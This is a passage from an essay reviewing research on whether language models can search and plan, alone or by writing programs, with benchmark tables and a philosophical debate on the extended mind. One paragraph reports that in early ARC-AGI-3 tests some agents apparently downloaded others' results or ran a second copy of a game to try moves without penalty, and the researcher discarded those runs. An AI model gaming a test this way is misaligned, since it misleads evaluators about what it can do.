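To explain the unaided scores, Guo and colleagues propose that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake the longer it has been working. Earlier calculations of this kind, such as Lawsen's, assumed a steady error rate. Here the chance of an error at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where ε₀ is the basic error rate, γ is how quickly errors increase, and L is roughly the number of steps over which the model can keep track of its own work. If the model makes no mistake before a given step, its chance of getting that step right is 1 − ε(d). Multiplying these chances for m steps gives a probability of a perfect run of at most

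exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)).

The m(m + 1) term makes success fall increasingly fast as the solution gets longer. For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues estimate ε₀ at 0.02 and γ/L at 0.001, so the error rate rises from 3% at step 10 to 5% at step 30. The table compares the success rates predicted from these estimates with those for a constant 2% error rate and with GPT-4o's actual scores. The predictions use the paper's simplification of m(m + 1) to m².

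| Swaps needed | Steady 2% error rate | Growing error rate | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 78% | 78% |
| 22 | 64% | 51% | About 50% |
| 30 | 55% | 35% | 34% |
| 50 | 37% | 11% | Below 10% beyond this point |

Guo and colleagues chose the two numbers to fit these scores, so the close match isn't an independent test. But a statistical comparison on the individual puzzles favours a growing error rate over a steady one. A growing error rate also fits the million-move Hanoi result, where Meyerson and colleagues made a fresh, short request for each move, so the model never had to work from a long record of its own steps.

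The paper's "deterministic horizon" is the number of steps at which unaided accuracy falls to 50%. It ranges from 19 for the smallest Qwen model to 31 for o3-mini, with GPT-4o at 22 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 27. For 95% accuracy, the formula puts GPT-4o's limit at about 2.4 steps.

Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens as it produces the next one. They think attention spreads too thinly as the text grows, so the model loses track of the current order. In five models whose internals they could inspect, attention spread out more at later steps, and accuracy was lower where attention was spread more thinly. But both change with solution length, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

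Much of the remaining theory depends on assumptions. The data determine only the ratio γ/L, and Guo and colleagues chose the separate values of 0.15 and 150 themselves. They estimate that the measured spreading of attention accounts for about 11% of the growth in errors, and they attribute the other 89% to weaker attention on the most important tokens, which they didn't measure. They also derive a limit on how much information one layer of attention can carry. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's design, so they used GPT-3's and got a limit of about 18,000 bits. They acknowledge that this limit can't be what stops the model, since keeping track of 16 items takes only 44 bits.

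They call the horizon an architectural ceiling, meaning that it comes from the network's design and more training wouldn't raise it much. Their main evidence comes from one small model and one training set. Further training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 shortest solutions raised its score by only 0.9 percentage points. Telling models how many swaps the shortest solution needed helped somewhat more, adding 3.6 to 6.9 points.

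The range of 19 to 31 steps is probably not a general limit on unaided models, since models in the Apple study and in Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests wrote much longer correct plans. Keeping track of a shuffled row seems harder than continuing a regular pattern. The models are also old. Guo and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and the newest of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025. They ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort and limited visible answers to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest attempts.

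The paper reports similar gaps on tasks closer to ordinary work. On problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, GPT-4o scored 24% without tools and 86% with them. These results are harder to interpret than the puzzle scores because a software bug has no obvious starting position, target or list of moves to pass to a breadth-first search.

Guo and colleagues disclose that Jikun Wu is affiliated with two AI companies, Brain Investing Limited and Stellaris AI Limited, which may have a commercial interest in AI systems that use tools. They state that neither company funded the research or had any role in it. The affiliation is relevant because the paper recommends delegating this kind of task to tools, but the more important limitation is that the prompt gave the model a working solver.

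### Filling the blanks in a program

*Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, presents puzzles designed to stay hard for models with every ordinary programming tool. To make each puzzle, the team removes many of the variable names, numbers and operators from a complete Python program. The solver has to fill the blanks so that the program returns given outputs for given inputs, runs through its blocks of code in a prescribed order, and uses each number on a list exactly as often as the list says.

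A simplified version of their smallest example looks like this:

```
def puzzle(a, b):
    c = -NUMBER
    if (NAME OPERATOR NAME) == -10:
        NAME += NUMBER
    else:
        NAME += NUMBER
    return a + 2 * b + c
```

The solver must use 500 once and 0 twice. When a is 10 and b is 20, the program has to take the first branch and return 1,050. There are three variables, two numbers and 25 possible operators, which makes 16,200 ways to fill the eight blanks.

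A little arithmetic rules out most of the candidates. Without any of the listed numbers, the result would be 10 + 2 × 20 = 50, so the program has to add 1,000. The only large number available is 500, which adds 1,000 only if it goes into b, because b counts twice. So the first branch must add 500 to b, and both of the other numbers must be 0. The condition then has two solutions, a − b and c − a, which both equal −10. Any of the three variables can fill the blank in the other branch, because that branch never runs. That leaves 2 × 3 = 6 correct answers. Someone who reasons this way rules out thousands of candidates without trying them, much as Wentworth's shopper does.

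The real puzzles are far larger. The small ones average 59 blanks and have about 10^72 possible fillings, and the large ones average 366 blanks and have about 10^540. A computer that tested a billion fillings per second would need about 10^63 seconds to try every filling of a typical small puzzle, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

Li and colleagues ran five models from 2026 on 100 puzzles of each size. Each model worked in Pi, a harness for coding agents, with all the usual tools and a checker that reported the first rule a proposed answer broke. The models could write and run search programs in any language. The limits for each puzzle were one hour, $15 and 128 requests. The table gives the percentage of puzzles they solved.

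| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77% | 62% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67% | 53% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50% | 22% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 28% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% | 29% | 22% |

No model solved more than 54% of the large puzzles, even though these average only 133 lines of code. By contrast, an earlier model, GLM-5.2, solved all 1,600 tasks in CruxEval, an older test in which models must work out what a complete program does or which input produces a given output. A model with an interpreter can run a CruxEval program as given, but it has to fill in the blanks in a Codoku puzzle before it can run the code.

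The scores depend partly on the limits on time, money and requests. Of the 876 failed runs, 784 ended because the model reached one of these limits, usually time. Li and colleagues tried doubling all three for GPT-5.6 Sol on 54 large puzzles, which yielded eight more solutions. Asking for greater reasoning effort yielded eleven. The paper doesn't make clear which 54 puzzles these were, since GPT-5.6 Sol had originally solved 54 large puzzles and failed 46. More time would raise the scores, but these results suggest it wouldn't make the puzzles easy.

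### A model that changes its own search

The successful runs in Codoku are informative because the models had to decide what to search for. Li and colleagues used software to search the records of these runs for keywords suggesting different methods, so the figures are rough. Depending on the model and the size of the puzzle, between 14% and 67% of the successful runs used algebra to work out values inside the program. Up to 15% used a constraint solver, and at most 5% filled in all the blanks in a single attempt.

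In one run, Claude Opus 5 spent 36 minutes on a small puzzle that none of the other four models solved within an hour. It first read the checker's source code to learn what the checker would accept. The puzzle's outputs were checksums, each calculated from several variables. Claude used algebra to work out which variables were still unknown, then wrote a program to test fillings for two parts of the puzzle. The program found 824 combinations that matched the individual checksums.

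The puzzle also had a combined checksum for the three example inputs. Claude rewrote this condition as an equation about remainders after division and found 17 possible values for one variable. None looked easy to produce with the code in the puzzle, so Claude tried random fillings for that part and filtered them with the equation. After 96 million failures, it checked its algebra and noticed that the random fillings kept producing the same few results. It changed which operators the program could choose, which gave more varied results, and soon found a match. It then filled the remaining blanks in 80 ways, ran them all through the checker, and submitted one of the two that passed.

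The interpreter did the counting and sampling in this run, but Claude decided what the programs should look for and when to give up on a method. Oliver Sourbut describes search as involving weighing proposals that one could reject, and on that account this is good evidence that both Claude and its programs searched. Li and colleagues generated the puzzle from scratch, so Claude couldn't have remembered the answer. The evidence is still too narrow to meet Wentworth's definition, because every Codoku puzzle is the same kind of task and comes with complete rules and a checker.

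### Which puzzles yield to a program

The results with code vary widely. The table shows who wrote each solver and what it had to do. Song and colleagues' results combine all four models, with 20 attempts at each size.

| Task | Who wrote the solver | What would solve it | Result with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 to 13 disks | Model | A textbook recipe | 20 of 20 attempts |
| Blocks World, 3 to 13 blocks | Model | A simple procedure | 13 of 20 attempts |
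| River Crossing, 3 or 5 pairs | Model | A small search | 4 of 20 attempts in Song and colleagues' tests |
| River Crossing, 20 pairs, boat for 4 | Model | A repeating pattern or a small search | One of two models |
| Checker Jumping, 3 on each side | Model | A search of at most 140 arrangements | 0 of 20 attempts |
| PermutationProbe, more than 20 swaps | Researchers | Sorting | 76% to 94% |
| Codoku, large | Model | Narrowing down about 10^540 fillings | 11% to 54% |

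A puzzle with a known algorithm is easy to solve, however many positions it has. Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks has about 1.6 million arrangements and PermutationProbe has up to 21 trillion, but a short program can solve either without searching through alternative moves. An interpreter removes nearly all the difficulty of these puzzles, because the model only has to reproduce the algorithm and the computer keeps track of the steps.

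If a puzzle has no recipe, a plain search is enough when the number of positions is small. The model still needs to get the rules right, and the results for River Crossing and Checker Jumping suggest that models in 2025 often didn't. Testing and fixing the program probably helps a great deal with this. o4-mini could do so in ChatGPT, as could the models in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

The number of positions depends on how the puzzle is represented, though. Counting people instead of naming them reduces the 20-pair river crossing from trillions of positions to 122. A model that finds such a representation can solve a puzzle that a program written straight from the rules could not, so part of the work of searching can happen when the model formalizes the puzzle.

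When no such shortcut is available, the search needs a good heuristic. Distance to the exit is a useful guide in a maze, but closeness to the target checksum is a poor one in a Codoku puzzle, because a filling with one wrong operator can give an output far from the target, and a filling that is wrong almost everywhere can come close by accident. Failed attempts therefore give the search program little guidance, and the model has to use algebra to split the problem into parts. Sokoban caused a similar difficulty in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment on model-written heuristics, where DeepSeek-R1's function did little better than blind search.

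An opponent adds another difficulty. The solver for a one-player puzzle can return a fixed list of moves, but a program that plays a game needs a reply to every move the opponent might make. If each player makes three moves and the opponent always has ten options, a complete plan for the player who starts contains 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 moves instead of three. If both players always have ten options, a full search has to consider a million ways the game could go. In longer games, the program usually has to stop looking ahead at some point and estimate who is winning, and the model has to write the code for that estimate before the game begins.

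This may help explain the results of *PuzzlePlex* (October 2025), where scores fell when models had to write a program to play for them. A model that chooses its own moves can adjust its plan to the actual position, while a program can respond only in ways the model coded in advance. Games with a known winning method are an exception. In Nim, where two players take turns removing counters from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes gives a winning move whenever there is one, and a model that recalls it can write a perfect player in a few lines of code.

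## Problems whose rules or goals are not given

The prompts for the Apple puzzles and for Codoku gave every rule and defined exactly what counted as a solution, so much of the formalization was already done. Because most real requests specify far less, puzzle scores alone can't show that a model's search is general.

Sometimes the rules are unknown. A new employee doesn't know which expenses the finance department will approve, and may have to find out by submitting some. Sometimes nobody can write the goal as a test a program could run, such as whether a speech will move its audience. And sometimes a plan is too expensive to check, as with a company merger, which can't be fully tested without carrying it out.

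### A weekend by the sea

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to plan "a relaxing weekend by the sea with my father, not too expensive". There are 12 seaside towns within reach, three free weekends, ten trains each way and 25 hotels in each town, which makes 12 × 3 × 10 × 10 × 25 = 90,000 possible trips. Given the prices and timetables, a program can check every trip almost instantly and drop those that cost more than £400 or end after ten at night. The agent had to choose these limits itself, because the request doesn't specify them.

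The program then needs a way to rank the remaining trips. Say one costs £260 and involves eight hours of travel, while another costs £380 and involves three. If the agent treats an hour of travel as equivalent to £20, the totals are 260 + 8 × 20 = £420 and 380 + 3 × 20 = £440, so the program recommends the first trip. Above £24 an hour, it recommends the second. The right figure depends on how the father copes with long journeys, which the agent can't learn by searching through more trips. It has to ask or make a sensible guess.

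Some of the rules are missing too. The agent may not know that the hotel's lift is broken or that the coast path floods at high tide, and if the code leaves these facts out, the program can return a plan that won't work. The agent could check the lift by phoning the hotel. But the only way to fully test whether the weekend is relaxing is to go, and there are only three free weekends.

The agent doesn't have to turn the whole goal into code. A program could cut the 90,000 trips down to 20, and the model or the person could then read the hotel descriptions and choose. The goal can change during planning, since the person might look at the list and realize that they would rather drive. The model could also rate thousands of trips itself, but its ratings would be imperfect. The more trips a program compares using those ratings, the more likely it is that the winner is one the model overrated,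 such as a trip with a noisy hotel that advertises itself as quiet.

### Where the generality comes from

The search loop in the River Crossing program would also work for problems about blocks or numbers if the positions, moves and goal test were changed. This suggests that when a system searches by writing programs, its generality depends on how many kinds of problems the model can formalize. If the model can formalize almost any problem, then the model and its programs can search for a plan for almost any goal.

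Formalization is also hard to reduce to a recipe, because turning a request into states and moves requires some idea of how problems naturally break down. Leon Lang made a similar point about problem relaxation in a comment on Wentworth's post. He doubted that "relax the problem" was a clear instruction, because anyone following it already needs the same kind of understanding.

A critic could object that a system that searches only what it can formalize is a collection of narrow solvers. Each program handles one kind of problem, and the collection may cover only the kinds for which people have already published similar code. Given any other kind, the system may solve an easier problem instead. For example, someone who asks for a relaxing weekend may get the trip with the best score, with no indication in the output that the score didn't account for the building site next to the hotel.

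People also rely on simplified models. Wentworth's grocery shopper ignores the exact route and the space in the car until later, and an engineer may check a bridge by treating it as a set of ideal beams. We still consider them general problem solvers because they can make a new simplification for a new problem and replace it when it fails. The comparison isn't exact, because a program needs a definition of "nearby" before it runs, while the shopper can leave it vague until it matters.

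Whether the objection applies to a model therefore depends on whether the model can also make new simplifications and replace bad ones. If it only has familiar solvers, it should do badly when a problem looks familiar but works differently, or when it has to discover the rules. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Wentworth's post, argued that agents in the real world often face problems for which they can't have memorized even a roughly correct response.

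### Familiar words with unfamiliar rules

The puzzle game Baba Is You is a good source of test problems that look familiar but work differently. Its rules are sentences on the board, made of word blocks that the player can push. While WALL, IS and STOP stand in a row, walls block movement. If the player pushes one of these blocks out of line, walls no longer block anything. If the board contains WALL IS YOU, the player controls the walls.

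*Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave models a map of each level and a list of the rules in force. The models were tested on 45 levels with ordinary rules, 45 with rules that clash with common sense, such as LAVA IS SAFE, and 50 in which the player has to change the rules during play. Most models either listed their moves or wrote a Python script to solve the level, but they could not run the script and correct it. The table also includes two systems in which a model wrote the rules as code for a separate planner.

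| Who solved the levels, and how | Ordinary rules | Clashing rules | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, listing moves | 58% | 13% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, script | 69% | 31% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, listing moves | 62% | 13% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, script | 71% | 31% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, script | 62% | 53% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, rules for a planner, one attempt | 24% | 13% | 8% |
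| GPT-4o, rules for a planner, with revisions | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| Specially trained 7B model, rules for a planner | 93% | 76% | 62% |
| People | 96% | 82% | 78% |

Claude's scripts solved fewer than half as many levels when the rules clashed with common sense as when they did not. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "semantic inertia", in which a word's usual meaning overrides the stated rule, so a model may write code in which lava still kills. Their explanation is not based on a count of the mistakes in the failed scripts. The clashing levels may also be harder for other reasons, since people did worse on them too. The score of Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, fell much less than Claude's or Gemini's.

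A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence. In 45 situations, Xu and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to the move that followed the rules with the probability it gave to the move the words would normally suggest. When the prompt stated the rules in prose, Llama-3-70B gave the wrong move a probability 18 percentage points higher than the right one, on average. The right move's probability was 29 points higher when the rules were in a code-like form.

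With prose, the larger models in all three families Xu and colleagues tested did worse than the smaller ones. This didn't hold for whole levels. When asked to reason step by step and list their moves, Qwen2.5-72B solved 20% of the clashing levels and its 7-billion-parameter version solved 7%.

Using GPT-4o's first attempt at writing the rules as code, the planner could solve only 13% of the clashing levels. When GPT-4o could see how its code performed and rewrite it, the planner could solve 53%. As in Cao and colleagues' experiments, the model could often repair a wrong formalization once something revealed the mistake.

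The specially trained model did best, but Xu and colleagues had trained it on about 600 pairs of examples from the same game. Each pair showed the same board under contradictory rules, so the model had to read the rules to get the code right. Its score is good evidence that training can reduce this kind of error, but little evidence of how it would formalize a different problem.

### Writing a game's rules as a program

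Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model could turn a game's written rules into a working copy of the game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of each game and records of five matches between players who moved at random, and Gemini wrote the game as a Python program. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists what such a program must provide before a standard search can use it: the legal moves, the position after each move, whose turn it is, what each player can see and the final payoffs.

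Software turned the recorded moves into tests. When the program predicted something wrong, the software sent the error to Gemini, which revised the program until it passed every test or the budget ran out. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method, then used the finished program to choose moves. Before each real move, it simulated 1,000 games from the current position, concentrating on the moves that had worked best so far.

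The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, given the same rules and records. The search with Gemini's program did as well or better in nine of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as the same search using the correct game code. Lehrach and colleagues had invented four of the ten games, so Gemini couldn't have copied code for these from the internet, although two were variants of chess and tic-tac-toe.

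Card games were harder, because Gemini also had to write a function for guessing the cards that a player can't see. It never wrote a fully accurate program for gin rummy, where scoring takes several stages. After 500 requests, the program still got between a fifth and a quarter of the test moves wrong. Search using this program still beat Gemini playing alone, because Gemini was such a weak player without search.

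A program can also pass its tests and still lead to poor play, according to *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026). The tests come from random games, in which some rules rarely matter. Suppose a rule affects one move in a thousand, and each of the five recorded games has 40 moves. The chance that the rule never comes up is 0.999^200, or about 82%. The tests would then miss a mistake in the code for that rule. The mistake could make play much worse later, because a search for winning positions will favor any position that the program wrongly counts as a win.

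These results show that a model can formalize games it has never seen if someone has written down the rules. The researchers also decided which functions the program needed and which search would use them, so Gemini didn't have to work out what kind of problem it was solving.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, the player gets no rules. Each game has several levels and takes place on a grid of coloured cells. The player sees the grid and knows which actions are available, but has to find out what they do and how to complete a level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games.

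The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline, so experimenting can lower the score. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. A typical person would therefore score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

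*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) notes that leading AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, while its older GPT-5.5 had 0.4%. In September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the same standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. Both of Astra's scores are for games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

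The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores at four of the six reasoning settings that ARC Prize tested.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
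| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large for about two months.

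The memory settings also helped the older model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness and 38.3% when its reasoning was preserved and its history condensed. According to OpenAI, the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible, because discovering rules requires making many observations and remembering them. How much of the higher score should be credited to the model is a separate question.

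Astra's notes from the standard harness show that it was formalizing the games. It invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. In one game, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a mechanism and the second is its new length. Astra wrote down the states and moves and planned in text, so it formalized the games without a solver program.

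The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Astra only has a fixed collection of solvers, because it had to discover how each unpublished game worked. But the games have a lot in common. ARC Prize describes them as deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Programs that model an unknown game

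ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. There, Astra built its own tools for each game, including programs that read the board, modelled the rules and searched for plans. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes. It later added one for combat, one for moving guards and one that compared its predictions with what happened. Astra chose what to model and extended the model when the game turned out to have more rules.

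Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at the AI company SingularityNET, had already built an agent that was required to work this way. It ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and kept a Python program of the rules it had worked out so far. After each change to the program, it was supposed to replay all its past actions there and check that every cell of the predicted grid matched the recorded one. It then used the program to look for a plan. While it carried out the plan in the real game, other software stopped it at the first wrong prediction. Only actions in the real game counted towards the score, so the agent could try out plans in the program without affecting it.

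With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58% on the 25 public games and completed 15 of them. Rodionov suspects that many of its failures came from settling too early on a wrong set of rules and then refining it without considering others. He suggests asking the agent to choose actions that could disprove its current model, or having several agents develop rival models.

In earlier versions of the test, some agents avoided having to discover the rules. One run appears to have identified its game and downloaded a record of someone else's results. Another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without penalty, which would have given it a perfect model of the game without formalizing the rules. Rodionov discarded these results and closed the loopholes he had found.

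In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) then tested whether the program of the rules was necessary. He compared an agent that only had to describe the rules in words with others that also had to maintain a program of them. The most demanding version also received tools for checking its program against past observations and regular prompts to simplify it. The table gives average scores on the public games for three of the four versions. Rodionov updated the software before testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

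| Model and reasoning effort | Rules in words | Program as well | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59% | 51% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96% | Not tested | 99% |

On its own, requiring a program helped in only one of the four settings where Rodionov tested it, and GPT-5.5 did better without the requirement. The version with simplification and checking always performed best, but it used about 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as the version that used words. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that used words completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

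All of these agents could run code, including the one that described the rules in words, which could write short scripts. The comparison therefore measures the value of maintaining a complete program, not of being able to run code. On the same 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96% in Rodionov's setup and 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, which preserved its reasoning but gave it no tools. This suggests that running code helped a great deal, but it may not explain the whole difference, because Rodionov's agent also had files for its notes and was prompted to analyse its failures.

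The near-perfect scores should be treated with some caution, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, which may have been in its training data. Rodionov also ran each version only once per game, and single runs could go badly wrong. In a batch he later discarded because of a computer failure, one agent took 1,008 actions to complete the first level of a game, where the human baseline was 61.

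The goal of each of these games can be written as a test. The agent has to discover the goal, but the game's software already checks for it and reports when the agent has completed a level. An agent planning a weekend by the sea gets no such signal. If the father says on Sunday evening that he enjoyed himself, the agent learns something about his tastes, but it still can't tell whether he would have preferred one of the other 89,999 trips.

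## Whether a program's search belongs to the model that wrote it

When GPT-6 Astra had a sandbox for the maze games in ARC-AGI-3, it wrote a program that found the routes. It seems natural to say that Astra found the routes, but also that it only wrote the program that did. More test scores won't settle which description is right, because the two sides accept the same scores and disagree about what should count as "the model".

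### The case for leaving tools out

Schepanowski and Ling banned code from their 8-puzzle tests because they wanted to know how well a model keeps track of a changing board and plans towards a goal. They accept that "using tools is itself a form of reasoning" and that models can often solve such puzzles by writing basic search code. But they argue that code "largely masks planning and state tracking", because the search program does both and the model never has to devise a long-term strategy or stick to one. A correct answer would mostly show that the model can write working code, which other tests already measure.

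The argument depends on the program doing the planning. That's true of the 8-puzzle, where a textbook search can cover every position and the model doesn't need to know which tile to move. It's much less true of Codoku, where Claude Opus 5 had to decide what its programs should look for, so its code revealed a good deal about its planning. Code doesn't show a model's planning when a standard program is enough, as it was for most of the puzzles in the 2025 dispute.

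Schepanowski and Ling add that once a model uses tools, its performance can't be attributed solely to the model. This is right, but it leaves open how much credit the model deserves. They also write that the results "challenge the vision of deploying LLMs as autonomous agents", but their own reasoning doesn't support this conclusion. They excluded code to isolate one ability, and deployed agents may not need that ability because they can usually run code.

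Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, defends the Apple study on other grounds. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he accepts that many people would also make mistakes with eight disks, which he considers a weakness in the study's argument. He answers that people invented computers and calculators to do long, tedious calculations reliably. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) should combine "human adaptiveness with computational brute force and reliability", and he wouldn't trust the world's infrastructure to a system that can't do arithmetic.

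That description sounds rather like a language model with an interpreter, where the model adapts to the problem and the interpreter provides the brute force. Marcus recognizes the similarity in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, where he calls it "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI" that models can solve some of the puzzles with code. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic methods such as logic and ordinary programs, and he has recommended it for years. So he doesn't object to the combined system, but he denies that it is reliable or general yet, and points out that the Python code models write isn't reliable either.

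He also compares the Apple test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. Software could produce the answers instantly, but the teacher already knows them and wants to find out whether the students understand the subject. A model could likewise download code for Hanoi without understanding the puzzle, and the code would be less useful if the problem were new or conditions kept changing.

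How well the comparison works depends on the exam question. If the teacher asks for the area under y = x² between 0 and 3, a student who understands integration can write x³/3, put in the two limits and get 9. If the teacher instead asks the student to divide the area into 1,000 thin strips and add them up by hand, the question mainly tests patience, and a student who writes a program for it has probably shown more understanding than one who makes an arithmetic mistake partway through. Listing 255 Hanoi moves is like adding up the strips. The 8-puzzle is closer to a good exam question, because its solutions are short and the difficulty is in finding them.

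Marcus's worry about downloaded code applies to Hanoi and the other familiar puzzles, but less to the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games, where Astra had to write its own tools.

### The case for counting the tools

The critic who reran the Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet asks why we should judge a language model by itself when people use it as part of a larger system. Even ordinary chatbot apps give the model an interpreter and internet access. He concedes that a language model alone may be unable to reason the way the Apple researchers require, but he thinks one with a simple interpreter definitely can.

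He also says he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake, and would write a script instead. By the Apple study's logic, he would lack general reasoning too. The intelligence he cares about includes noticing that a program would do a job better and writing that program.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a faulty list of moves that a model can't reason, but it is weaker as evidence that the model can search. We don't need the critic's Hanoi script to show that he can plan, because we have plenty of other reasons to believe it. We are still trying to establish whether a language model can plan, and a script it may have memorized is weak evidence that it can.

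Khan and colleagues at Pfizer complain that a ban on tools turns a model into a "human simulator" that copies out thousands of steps, when it could be a "problem solver". They still see some use in testing without tools, to measure how much the text-only format hinders the model. Sean Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, also allows for testing both with and without tools. He thinks it makes sense to study the model alone if we want to know what abilities emerge from training a system to predict text. But many commercial products also include a search engine or a way to run Python.

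The software around a language model can affect performance even without an interpreter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models coordinated badly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They played reasonably well once their developers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The larger system may have an ability that the model lacks, so studies with seemingly conflicting results about what models can do may have tested different things.

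Counting the whole system requires deciding which sources of help are part of it. If every source counts, a model that can email a mathematician is as good at mathematics as the mathematician. Counting the interpreter but not the mathematician requires a reason, and philosophers have argued about similar distinctions in people for decades.

### Notebooks and calculators as parts of a mind

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Imagining how a shape would look after a quarter turn takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Experiments by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio suggest that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit.

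Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that can rotate the shape as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if we would readily call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should call it thinking when it happens elsewhere, which philosophers call the parity principle. Applied to language models, the principle suggests that if a breadth-first search inside the network would be the model's own, the same search in an interpreter should be too.

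Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and does the same. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. They say the same about Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

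The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in this argument. The first is about processes, such as calculation by someone who always carries a calculator and uses it consistently. The second, which she considers more contentious, is about beliefs, such as Otto's. Search is a process, so someone can count an interpreter's search as the model's without accepting that Otto's beliefs are in his notebook.

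Not every tool counts as part of its user's mind. Otto's notebook is always with him, he can easily look things up in it, and he trusts what he reads there. He also wrote the information down because he had accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. A guidebook that he consulted once would be a much weaker case. By this reasoning, an interpreter that a model has in every session is a better candidate than one that researchers switch on for a single experiment.

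Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real thinking must be portable, so anything a person can lose or leave at home is just an extra. They agree that the portable part is interesting in its own right, which is enough to justify Schepanowski and Ling's tests. But they deny that it is the whole mind, because the brain also loses abilities, for example during sleep. They require only that a tool be available when its user needs it.

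The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that being connected to a thinker does not make something part of that thinker. The kidneys can filter blood only while the heart pumps it through them, but the heart does none of the filtering. Similarly, a model could start a search program, wait for it and rely on its answer while only the program searched. Adams and Aizawa also think that something must distinguish thought from other processes, and they propose that thought involves symbols with a meaning of their own, whereas the words in a notebook have meaning only because people use them in a certain way.

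Another weakness of the parity principle is that it also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that a calculator on a desk doesn't think can conclude that a calculator in the brain wouldn't either. The principle requires treating the two alike but doesn't establish whether either one thinks, so it persuades only people who already believe the one in the brain would.

Adams and Aizawa's point about meaning has little bearing on search. The definitions of search from Wentworth and from Hubinger and colleagues refer to goals, plans and algorithms, and a route finder can search a map without understanding anything. Adams and Aizawa's point about connection is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't make questions about the whole system pointless. A doctor may reasonably ask what the heart can do or whether the patient's body can clean its own blood, and the answer to one question doesn't settle the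 other.

### Language models as extended systems

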